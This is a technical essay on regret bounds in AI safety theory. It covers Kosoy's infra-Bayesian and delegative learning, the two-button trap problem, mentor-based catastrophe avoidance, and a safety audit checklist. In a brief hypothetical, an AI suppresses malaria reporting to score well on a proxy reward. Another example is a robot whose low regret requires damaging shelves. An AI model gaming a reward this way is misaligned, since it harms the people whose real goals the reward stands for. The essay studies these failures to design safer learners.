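Kosoy's repair separates two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty concerns facts the agent should learn, while *aleatoric* uncertainty concerns randomness it can only take into account. Kosoy proposes treating uncertainty about the password as aleatoric, because only trial and error can reveal the password.

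Suppose each of the $2^{40}$ passwords is a separate hypothesis. The benchmark in each environment is then a policy that knows the password, and every learner has high regret on average. If we instead describe a single environment with a random password, the best policy is to try the passwords in turn, and an agent that does this has no regret. The agent's behaviour and expected reward are the same under both descriptions, but regret in the second excludes the value of knowing the password.

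If we could treat any information as random, however, we could merge all hypotheses into one environment and excuse every failure to learn. Kosoy suggests using *sophistication*, a measure from algorithmic statistics, to separate structured information from random information. We split the description of an environment into a program and an input that together are nearly as short as possible. The length of the shortest program that allows this is the amount of structured information, and the input contains the random part. For the password game, the program contains the rules and the input is the password.

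Kosoy hopes for regret bounds that treat the two amounts separately, but as of 2023 none had been proved. Such a bound would not remove the cryptographic barrier by itself. Sophistication also classifies the key in the hidden-key problem as random, but a policy with unlimited computing time could still work out the key from the labels. The benchmark would therefore need a limit on computing time too.

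### When the true environment is outside the class

An agent that can find a good policy for each of its hypotheses can usually simulate those hypotheses too. But the physical world involves far more computation than any agent inside it can perform, as Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. So no hypothesis the agent can use is exactly true.

Other agents cause the same problem. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, neither simulation finishes. Kosoy and Pathak describe a related difficulty, the *grain of truth problem*. A strategy with low regret against every opponent in a class may not belong to that class, so if two players both use such strategies, at least one of them may face an opponent outside its class.

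*Infra-Bayesianism* deals with this by using hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. For each action $a$, a hypothesis $h$ specifies a *credal set* $h(a)$, a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. Nature may choose any distribution from this set, may choose differently in each round, and may react to everything that has happened. If $h$ is true in this sense, the *infra-Bayesian regret* is

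$$\text{Reg}_T = T \cdot \max_a \min_{P \in h(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

The benchmark is the reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew $h$ but not nature's choices.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates this with traffic lights. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema, and another road crosses both routes. The average number of trips is constant, but the split between beach and cinema changes unpredictably, partly in response to the lights.

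Suppose there are 1,000 such trips a day and 500 on the crossing road, and that each junction has a one-minute cycle. With equal red and green times, drivers wait a total of 15,000 seconds a day however the trips are split, and no other setting guarantees less. If everyone went to the beach every day, the best setting in hindsight would reduce this to about 10,400 seconds, assuming each light lasts at least ten seconds. Regret against the best setting in hindsight would use the lower figure, while infra-Bayesian regret uses 15,000. The learner starts without knowing the average numbers of trips, and Kosoy's algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in this example, up to log factors.

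A more specific hypothesis can raise the standard that the learner must meet. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret on all of them must do about as well as the best guarantee of any true hypothesis. For example, if the class includes the true hypothesis that at least 90% of the neighbourhood's trips go to the beach, the learner must achieve the shorter waiting time that this makes possible.

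Credal sets can also describe uncertainty about which environment is the true one. Pathak suggests measuring regret under the least favourable prior in such a set. This is worst-case regret if the set contains every prior and Bayesian regret if it contains only one. Sets between these extremes give guarantees intermediate between those that hold for each environment and those that hold on average.

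### Which new results are computationally efficient

Most of the published progress since 2023 concerns how much data learning requires rather than how much computation. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* gives no guarantee on its algorithm's running time. Appel and Kosoy cover a much wider range of problems, including episodic learning in which nature partly controls the transitions between states. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, they achieve regret of order $H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$ up to log factors, where the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. They state that their algorithm is not computationally efficient and leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

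For finite classes of hypotheses, the algorithm estimates the environment with a kind of prediction market, an idea that comes partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor gains whenever the odds contradict it, so the odds can't contradict it for long. Another bettor gains whenever the market overestimates the reward. This bettor is needed because a true hypothesis may imply only that the reward is at least 0.7, and odds that predict 0.9 are consistent with that even if the real reward is always 0.8.

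With $2^{100}$ hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the market's total error (a sum of squared distances from the true hypothesis) is at most about 75 over any number of rounds. But the algorithm updates every bettor's wealth in every round, so, like Hedge, it is far too slow for a class of this size.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies pure prediction with hypotheses that allow several labels. For example, a Python file that begins with "2=" must continue with another "=", but after that many symbols are possible. The learner predicts a set of labels, and the prediction is correct if it contains the actual label and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out.

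The learner can make mistakes here without noticing. Suppose one unknown position always has the label 1, and the others can have either label. A learner that predicts "either" at that position is wrong, but seeing a 1 there does not reveal the mistake. For any class with finitely many labels, Kosoy proves that the lowest achievable number of mistakes stays constant, grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, or equals $T$. The algorithm for the middle case keeps a weight for every hypothesis, so it is no faster than Hedge.

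The first efficient algorithm in this line of work is Kosoy and Pathak's, from October 2026. In their setting, actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the action to the average outcome. A simpler version of their learner, for which they don't yet consider computing time, shows the idea:

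1. Keep an ellipsoid of action-outcome pairs that seem possible. It starts small.
2. If some action has no outcome in the ellipsoid, try that action. Otherwise, take the action whose worst outcome in the ellipsoid is best.
3. Repeat the action for $n$ rounds and average the outcomes. If the result lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

At first, the ellipsoid leaves out many bad outcomes, so the learner is too optimistic about untried actions and discovers this by taking them. Each enlargement of the ellipsoid increases its volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about $\log n$ enlargements. Regret is of order $n + T/\sqrt{n}$ up to log factors, which is $T^{2/3}$ for the best choice of $n$. The full algorithm achieves $\sqrt{T}$ regret in polynomial time, provided that the equations never describe a plane that barely touches the ball of outcomes.

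Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalizations of this problem are NP-hard. Their theorem does not cover the traffic example, where waiting time depends on products of light durations and traffic. It also covers only bandit problems, where no state carries over from one round to the next, so it is still far from meeting the fourth requirement for a frugal universal prior.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent for small problems of this kind. The agent stores only the corner points of its belief set, since only these can determine the worst case. In the paper's experiments, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents and chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem.

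### Metacognitive agents

Besides acting in the world, Kosoy's *metacognitive agents* can run programs and observe their output, and they form beliefs from experience about programs they haven't run. "The world behaves like program $p$" is then a simple hypothesis even if $p$ would take a million years to finish, and an agent can consider it while remaining uncertain about what $p$ does. The agent can therefore describe a world more complex than itself, if that world is computable.

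Running a program rarely does permanent damage, although Kosoy mentions exceptions, such as code that exploits a flaw in the hardware. The agent can therefore learn about computations by trial and error, even when doing so in the outside world would be dangerous. Kosoy hopes the agent could use this knowledge to plan around traps and improve its own learning algorithm.

One starting point is the theory of learning *automata*, machines with finitely many states. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton with a polynomial number of queries. Some queries are about what the automaton does on a particular input, and the agent can answer these by running a program. Others are for an input on which the current guess is wrong, and the agent can answer these by acting on its guess until it makes an error.

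In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls this framework increasingly important but says it has not yet been analyzed in depth. The framework cannot remove the NP-hardness of planning with traps, because a metacognitive agent that runs in polynomial time is still a polynomial-time algorithm. It could help only with problems where experience with some computations carries over to others.

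### The alignment criterion

Kosoy proposes calling an AI approximately aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility under the user's own beliefs. The AI can still use its superior knowledge under this definition. If it starts from the user's beliefs and sees more evidence, it will get better results than the user could, so a rational user would choose it.

A regret bound can contribute to the part of the criterion that concerns beliefs. Suppose the reward equals the user's utility and lies between 0 and 1 per step, and the learner $L$ has regret of at most $R$ in every environment of a class. Let $\zeta$ be the user's beliefs, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the user assigns to environments outside the class. Then for every comparison policy $\pi$,

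$$\mathbb{E}_{E \sim \zeta}[V(L, E)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \zeta}[V(\pi, E)] - R - \varepsilon T.$$

With $T = 10^6$, $R = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the AI's expected utility under the user's beliefs falls short of the best comparison policy's by at most 60,000, or 0.06 per step. The designer does not need to know $\zeta$, because the bound holds in each environment and so under any weighting of them. A bound on average regret under the designer's own prior would not have this advantage. Kosoy likewise concludes that differences between the user's prior and the AI's don't matter in a learnable setting but do when there are traps. An infra-Bayesian bound is weaker for the user, since it guarantees only the worst-case value of a true hypothesis.

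The bound does not help with the other part of the criterion, the utility function. People care about many things that an AI does not observe directly. If a user wants fewer people to have malaria but the reward depends only on the number of reported cases, an AI that prevents all reporting has no regret. One could replace the user's utility with its expected value given the AI's observations, but Kosoy points out that this averages over possible universes, so a guarantee about the expected value need not hold for the actual utility.

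Her own proposal, *Physicalist Superimitation*, is an AI that would identify its user among the agents in the world, infer the user's utility function from the policy the user followed before the AI began to influence it, and then pursue that utility. It was still an informal sketch in 2023.

### The 2018 objection

When Kosoy first described the agenda in 2018, a commenter argued that asymptotic optimality suits limited optimization problems but not decisions that steer a civilization. Kosoy had given the example of two buttons, one of which leads to heaven and the other to hell. The only way to find out which is which is to press one. No learner can have low regret in both environments, so a regret bound must exclude at least one of them. The commenter preferred to keep both environments, give up asymptotic optimality, and maximize expected utility under a fixed prior. Humanity can't learn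 how to prevent nuclear war by trial and error, and an agent that samples its hypotheses at random might start a war because it assigns a 5% probability to war being beneficial.

Kosoy replied that an agent need not test what it already has good reason to believe. She wanted to characterize environments in which an agent can learn enough about each danger before having to face it. She also pointed out that her guarantees are asymptotic in how far ahead the agent plans, not in time alone, so they don't allow the agent to lose most of the available value before it starts to behave well.

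When a commenter proposed using a fixed prior, Kosoy gave two reasons for keeping regret bounds. First, she suspected that even approximate Bayes-optimality is computationally feasible only for certain learnable classes. Second, an agent with a simple prior can do very badly in a particular world. For example, if it thinks raising its left arm might send it to hell, it will never raise the arm and find out otherwise. The commenter replied that evolution tries many priors and keeps those that work in our world.

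The NP-hardness of planning with traps supports Kosoy's suspicion, but it does not answer the commenter's objection that a civilization often can't recover from its mistakes. Regret bounds avoid that hardness by assuming that the agent can recover.

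## Judging whether a regret bound supports a safety claim

Even when an agent can recover from its mistakes, a regret bound limits only the total reward it loses. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and regret is at most 1,000 over a million steps. The agent could lose 0.001 of reward at every step, or it could cause two disasters that each reduce its total reward by 500. If the bound is on expected regret, it also allows a 0.1% chance of losing all reward from the first step on.

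### Harms that regret does not count

If the reward omits a harm, an agent with low regret may cause that harm, and sometimes it must do so to keep its regret low. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 per step on a route that damages the shelves and 0.9 on a careful route, and the reward ignores the damage. Each careful step then adds 0.1 to the robot's regret. A regret bound of 1,000 over a million steps allows at most 10,000 careful steps, so the robot must spend at least 990,000 steps on the damaging route, and more if the bound is tighter.

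The choice of comparison policy can also hide a danger. Suppose a careful human earns 0.8 per step, while an agent has a 10% chance of a fatal accident at the start and otherwise earns 0.9 per step. The agent's expected reward is 0.81 per step, so its regret against the human is negative. If the agent is compared with the best possible policy instead, it has no gains over that policy to offset its losses, so an expected regret of $R$ limits the probability of a disaster that reduces reward by $T$ to at most $R/T$.

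### The two-button problem

Kosoy's two buttons show why irreversible mistakes make low regret impossible without further assumptions. Let X and Y be two environments with buttons A and B. In X, pressing A first gives a reward of 1 in every step from then on, and pressing B first gives 0 forever. In Y, the buttons are swapped. Before the first press the two environments look the same, so the learner presses A with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected regret over $T$ steps is

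$$(1-p)\,T \text{ in X} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p\,T \text{ in Y}.$$

The learner's regrets in the two environments add up to $T$, so its regret is at least $T/2$ in one of them. More computing time doesn't help, because the learner has no data to compute with. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, and Leike credits a version of it to a 2005 book by Hutter.

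An agent can also create such a problem for itself by discarding information. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) considers planners whose world model predicts only the average result of an action. Suppose an attempt may last up to 1,000 time units, a direct crossing takes 100 and a detour takes 145. In one environment the crossing is always safe, and in the other it leaves the agent stuck with probability 10%, but the average predictions are the same, so the planner behaves the same way in both. Taking the detour wastes 45 units in the safe environment, and crossing loses at least 45 on average in the dangerous one. A planner that keeps track of the separate outcomes can avoid both losses.

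### What the usual assumptions exclude

Most regret bounds avoid the two-button problem by assuming that no mistake is permanent. The most direct way is to reset the agent at regular intervals. If each episode lasts 100 steps, even the worst mistake affects at most 100 steps. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that learners with guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter because they keep exploring at random, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery. For example, a learner that chooses between two buttons at random in 1% of its visits has a 0.5% chance of pressing the fatal one on each visit. Over 1,000 visits, it has a 99.3% chance of pressing that button at least once.

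Other bounds assume that the environment allows recovery. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible for $t$ steps and then switches to the best policy loses expected future value, compared with having behaved well throughout, by an amount that vanishes as $t$ grows. Suppose it takes 50 steps to recover from any mistake. An agent that looks 100 steps ahead loses half of its future reward, but one that looks 5,000 steps ahead loses only 1%. The environment is therefore recoverable if the agent's horizon keeps growing. With a fixed horizon, recovery would have to become ever faster for the loss to vanish. Leike proves that in recoverable environments, an agent whose value approaches the optimum on average has sublinear regret, provided its horizon grows more slowly than the time elapsed. The finite averaging time in Dong and colleagues' bound rules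 out permanent damage in a similar way.

One can also measure regret only from the learner's present situation, as in ordinary regret. Such a bound can hold in environments with traps, but it doesn't include the loss from falling into them.

Some researchers instead give the agent safety knowledge in advance. Plaut and colleagues cite work in which the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic, and other work in which it knows one fully safe policy and is reset periodically. Both approaches require someone to write down this knowledge.

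### Delegating to an advisor

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, an advisor can provide this knowledge while the agent learns. At each step, the agent either acts or passes control to the advisor, whose action it can observe. Kosoy assumes that the advisor is *$\epsilon$-sane*, meaning that it never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, and that in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$.

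Such an advisor can be far from optimal. If ten actions are all safe, an advisor who picks among them at random is $\epsilon$-sane for every $\epsilon$ below 0.1. Always delegating would therefore be safe but could have high regret.

The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Each describes an MDP and what the advisor would do in it. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, draw a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs.
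2. In each step, find the best action under this hypothesis. Take it only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis that remains. Otherwise, delegate.
3. Update the beliefs on what happens, including anything the advisor does. Discard every hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$.

In the two-button problem, a sane advisor presses only A in environment X and only B in environment Y. The hypotheses differ on whether the advisor would ever press A, so the agent delegates its first move and learns from the advisor's choice which environment it is in.

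In general, an action is safe if the true hypothesis remains on the list and the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. The agent also delegates a limited number of times, because it does so only when the advisor's choice is informative. Each delegation reduces the agent's uncertainty on average by at least order $\eta\epsilon$. The initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$.

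The threshold $\eta$ lets the agent ignore very unlikely dangers, but there is a chance of up to $\eta(N-1)$ that the agent discards the true hypothesis and loses its protection.

If the agent plans about $H$ steps ahead, Kosoy's bound on its regret per step in every one of the $N$ environments is

$$C\left(\frac{N^6 \ln N \,(1/\epsilon + A)(b+1)}{H}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $A$ is the number of actions, and $b$ measures how many steps' worth of reward the agent can lose through a recoverable mistake. With 10 hypotheses, 10 actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $b = 9$ and $C = 1$, the bound falls to 0.1 when $H$ is about $4.6 \times 10^{12}$. The agent then delegates at most about eight million times with at least 80% probability. If the regret only has to be low on average over the hypotheses, $N^2$ replaces $N^6$, and the required horizon falls to about 460 million steps.

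At each step, the algorithm goes through every remaining hypothesis, and it needs an optimal policy for each beforehand. Its computing time is therefore polynomial in $N$, but $N$ is $2^{100}$ for the class of all 100-bit programs. Hedge has the same computational problem, but its regret grows only with $\sqrt{\ln N}$. In Kosoy's bound for each environment, the required horizon grows faster than $N^6$, which is about $10^{180}$ for this class. The theorem also covers only finitely many states, and the agent must know its horizon in advance to set $\eta$ and the interval length.

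The assumption about the advisor may fail once the agent has changed the environment. When Kosoy described the method in 2018, a commenter gave the example of an AI building a nuclear reactor. An advisor who is sane when acting alone may not know what is safe in a half-finished reactor. Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning. The AI would have to keep the same kind of diary, which would contain an explanation of the reactor before anyone built it. This idea still needed a formal analysis.

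### Adding payoffs and multiplying them

A low average risk can still mean near-certain disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore define the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The overall probability of avoiding catastrophe is the *product* of the payoffs. Over a million rounds, sums and products compare as follows:

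| Risk per round | Total payoff lost | Chance of no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | practically zero |

The last row shows a total loss of $\sqrt{T}$, which is excellent by the usual standard of sublinear regret. For safety, the *total* regret must go to zero as the planned number of rounds grows, which Plaut and colleagues call *subconstant* regret.

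Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor, who shows it what to do whenever it asks. Their 2024 paper defines regret as the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. This difference is small if the mentor is almost certain to fail, even if the agent does much worse. For example, if the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1% and the agent's is one in a million, the regret is just under 0.01. In the version they presented in 2025, regret is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, which is about 9.2 in this example.

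The agent never observes its payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. It needs some other way to judge when it can act alone. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor does for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. If $\mu_t(x, a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ for input $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, they require

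$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \leq L \,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ and some constant $L$. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

### Why asking for help is not always enough

Even if the mentor is perfectly safe and local generalization holds, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues draw the inputs at random between 0 and 1 and divide this range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe. The other is safe at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is $L/2$ divided by the number of sections. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in any other.

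Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, and the agent has to guess there. It chooses the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds, each with an average catastrophe risk of 0.000025. Its probability of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 0.001%, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

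For every algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions, a suitable intermediate number of sections makes the worst-case regret approach 1 as $T$ grows. If there are too few sections, the agent can ask about all of them. If there are as many sections as rounds, the agent has a chance of at least about $e^{-L/2}$ of avoiding catastrophe even if it acts wrongly in every round.

A positive result therefore needs a limit on how complicated the mentor's policy can be. Plaut and colleagues assume that it belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or to one with finite VC dimension if the inputs are smoothed. In the case of two actions, their algorithm works as follows:

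1. Choose a finite *cover*, a list of policies that approximates every policy in the class, and run Hedge on it.
2. With a small probability, ask the mentor and lower the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, draw a policy according to the weights. Compare the current input with earlier ones for which the mentor recommended the action this policy proposes. If none is close enough, ask for help. If one is, take the action.

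Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the comparison in step 3 limits the risk of each. If the inputs are points in $n$ dimensions, then over $T$ rounds the total regret is at most of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is at most of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to log factors. In one dimension with a million rounds, these bounds are about 0.01 for the regret and 100,000 for the number of questions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

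The agent is more cautious from the first round if it is planned to run for more rounds, but subconstant regret doesn't mean that the risk falls as the agent runs. In the one-dimensional case, the agent treats an earlier input as close enough if the distance is at most 0.0022 when 10,000 rounds are planned, or 0.0001 when a million are planned.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve very little. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent with a mentor can also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025) showed that it can. Plaut and colleagues published the revised final version of the paper under a new title in 2026.

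They compare the agent with the mentor, each acting alone from the same starting state, so an agent that enters a trap the mentor avoids has high regret. The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. Start with a learner that sees the correct action after every round and makes at most $R(T)$ mistakes in $T$ rounds. Ask the mentor in about $k$ random rounds and train the learner only on those. It then makes at most about $(T/k) \cdot R(k)$ mistakes.
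2. Add the comparison with earlier inputs. If the agent asks for help whenever the nearest relevant input is more than $\varepsilon$ away, each mistake carries a risk of at most $L\varepsilon$. The total regret for catastrophes is then at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes.
3. Use the same agent in an MDP, without any changes. If its catastrophe regret is at most $R_c$ in every problem of the previous kind, its regret in reward is at most $(T+1) \cdot R_c$.

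The last step is surprising, because avoiding catastrophe in one environment doesn't ensure high reward there. It works because the agent sees only the mentor's answers, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and its guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose definitions that count particular transitions as harmful, and use them to show that the agent reaches any set of states about as often as the mentor does. The agent then loses at most $T R_c$ in reward from being in worse states than the mentor, and at most $R_c$ from taking worse actions in those states.

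Unlike Kosoy, they allow infinitely many states, but their agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward even if its advisor is mediocre.

### Working out the exponent

Choosing $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ gives a final regret bound of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to a log factor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first reduction leaves $T/k = T^{1/(2n+2)}$ mistakes. Each carries a risk of $\varepsilon = T^{-2/(2n+2)}$, so the catastrophe regret is $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Multiplying by $T$ gives the final exponent. The number of questions has the same exponent, because unfamiliar inputs require about $1/\varepsilon^n = T^{2n/(2n+2)}$ questions, which is less than $k$.

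The average regret is therefore about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ per step, and it falls to 0.1 after $10^{2n+2}$ steps. With $n = 2$ dimensions, that is a million steps. With $n = 10$, it is $10^{22}$ steps, which would take about 300,000 years at a billion steps per second. After a million steps in ten dimensions, the average regret is still about 0.53, and the agent asks for help in about half of all steps.

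These figures are optimistic because the full bound contains a factor of $L d \log T$, where $d$ is the dimension of the policy class. With $L = 1$, $d = 10$ and $n = 10$, including this factor raises the number of steps required from $10^{22}$ to more than $10^{95}$. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large $n$ and suggest that an initial set of examples could improve them.

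Traps don't cause this slow rate. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko for environments without traps has the same exponent. In both cases the learner must gather experience throughout an $n$-dimensional space.

The agent must also know $T$ in advance to choose $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Plaut and colleagues write that the agent can avoid this by restarting the algorithm with a doubled horizon each time, the same method that gives program-by-program regret bounds. But later stretches between restarts don't reduce the risk from earlier ones, so the bound on the total risk no longer goes to zero as $T$ grows. In ten dimensions, the bounds for all the stretches add up to about 32 times the bound for the first, so the first stretch must be long enough to make its own bound very small.

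### Do these algorithms run in polynomial time?

For a fixed dimension $d$ of the policy class, the size of the cover is polynomial in $T$, but it grows exponentially with $d$. In the 2024 algorithm, the cover for smoothed inputs can contain up to $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ policies, where $\varepsilon$ here is the accuracy of the cover. For one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, so the limit is 410,000 policies for $d = 1$ and about $10^{56}$ for $d = 10$. The algorithm's running time is at least proportional to the size of the cover times $T$, plus the time to construct the cover. The version for MDPs uses an even finer cover, and Plaut and colleagues concede that it isn't ready for practical use.

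If one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can remove this obstacle for the class of all short, fast mentor programs. Suppose the mentor's action is the label in the hidden-key prediction problem, each input is a new 128-bit string, and the other action is fatal. Any two inputs, treated as points in 128 dimensions, are at least 1 apart, so local generalization with $L = 1$ allows this mentor. Whenever a fast agent acts without asking, its chance of survival is about ½, so it can stay safe only by asking every time. An agent with unlimited computing time could work out the key and then stop asking.

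The proof would no longer apply if a designer replaced the cover with a neural network. The distance check would still limit the risk of each mistake to $L\varepsilon$, but nothing would limit the number of mistakes. With one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the MDP algorithm uses a distance threshold of 0.001, so the risks could add up to $1{,}000 L$. The distance check also has to be reliable. As Plaut and colleagues point out, it amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

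An optimization oracle doesn't solve the problem either. The reductions need a learner that makes very few mistakes, which is possible because the theorem assumes the mentor's policy is exactly in the class. Attias and colleagues show that even under this assumption, a learner with only an ERM oracle can make on the order of $2^d$ mistakes. If the mentor's policy may lie outside the class, *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) proves that an adversary can force high regret on any learner that makes few oracle calls. For a class of Littlestone dimension 1, a million rounds and 100 calls, the regret can be 4,900 or more. Even the usual regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ would be too much for the last reduction.

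### Learning without a mentor, and assisting a human

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain instead. The agent acts and learns only when it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, which in practice means when the input is familiar enough. The paper proves a regret bound for inputs that come from a fixed distribution, but the bound again depends exponentially on the dimension. Abstaining also helps only if doing nothing is safe, which it isn't in Kosoy's original two-button example, where the agent goes to hell unless it presses a button within a minute.

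In an *assistance game*, an AI helps a human whose goal it must learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that every pair of learning algorithms for the human and the assistant has regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$ in some game. If the human has only one possible action, the assistant faces an ordinary online learning problem, which has the same lower bound. An optimal guarantee of this kind makes the average loss vanish while the total loss keeps growing, so it can't support a claim that the total probability of a catastrophe is small.

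### A safety audit

Before relying on a regret bound for a safety claim, one can check six things.

1. **Reward.** Work out what the policy with the highest reward in the comparison class would do. If it would cause a harm that the reward omits, a low regret bound is evidence of danger.
2. **Comparators.** Calculate how safe the comparison policy is over the agent's whole working life. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk per step has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within a million steps, and an agent that matches this mentor is no safer.
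3. **Reversibility.** Try to fit both versions of the two-button problem into the theorem's class of environments. If both fit and the learner gets no help, its regret can't be sublinear unless the definition ignores lasting damage. If the theorem excludes one of them, find the assumption that does so and check whether it holds where the agent will work.
4. **Mentor.** Check whether the mentor can recognize danger in situations that the agent has created, and can answer in time. Then estimate the workload. In two dimensions, Plaut and colleagues' MDP bound allows about 100,000 questions in a million steps, or nearly 1,700 hours at a minute each.
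5. **Horizon.** Insert the planned number of steps into the full bound, including constants and log factors. Compare the result with the total risk that would be acceptable, since a small average can still add up to near-certain disaster.
6. **Computation.** Check that the deployed system runs the algorithm in the theorem, and that it can do so on the available machine before each action is due. If engineers have replaced a slow part with a faster one, find the step of the proof that used the slow part and prove that step again for the replacement.
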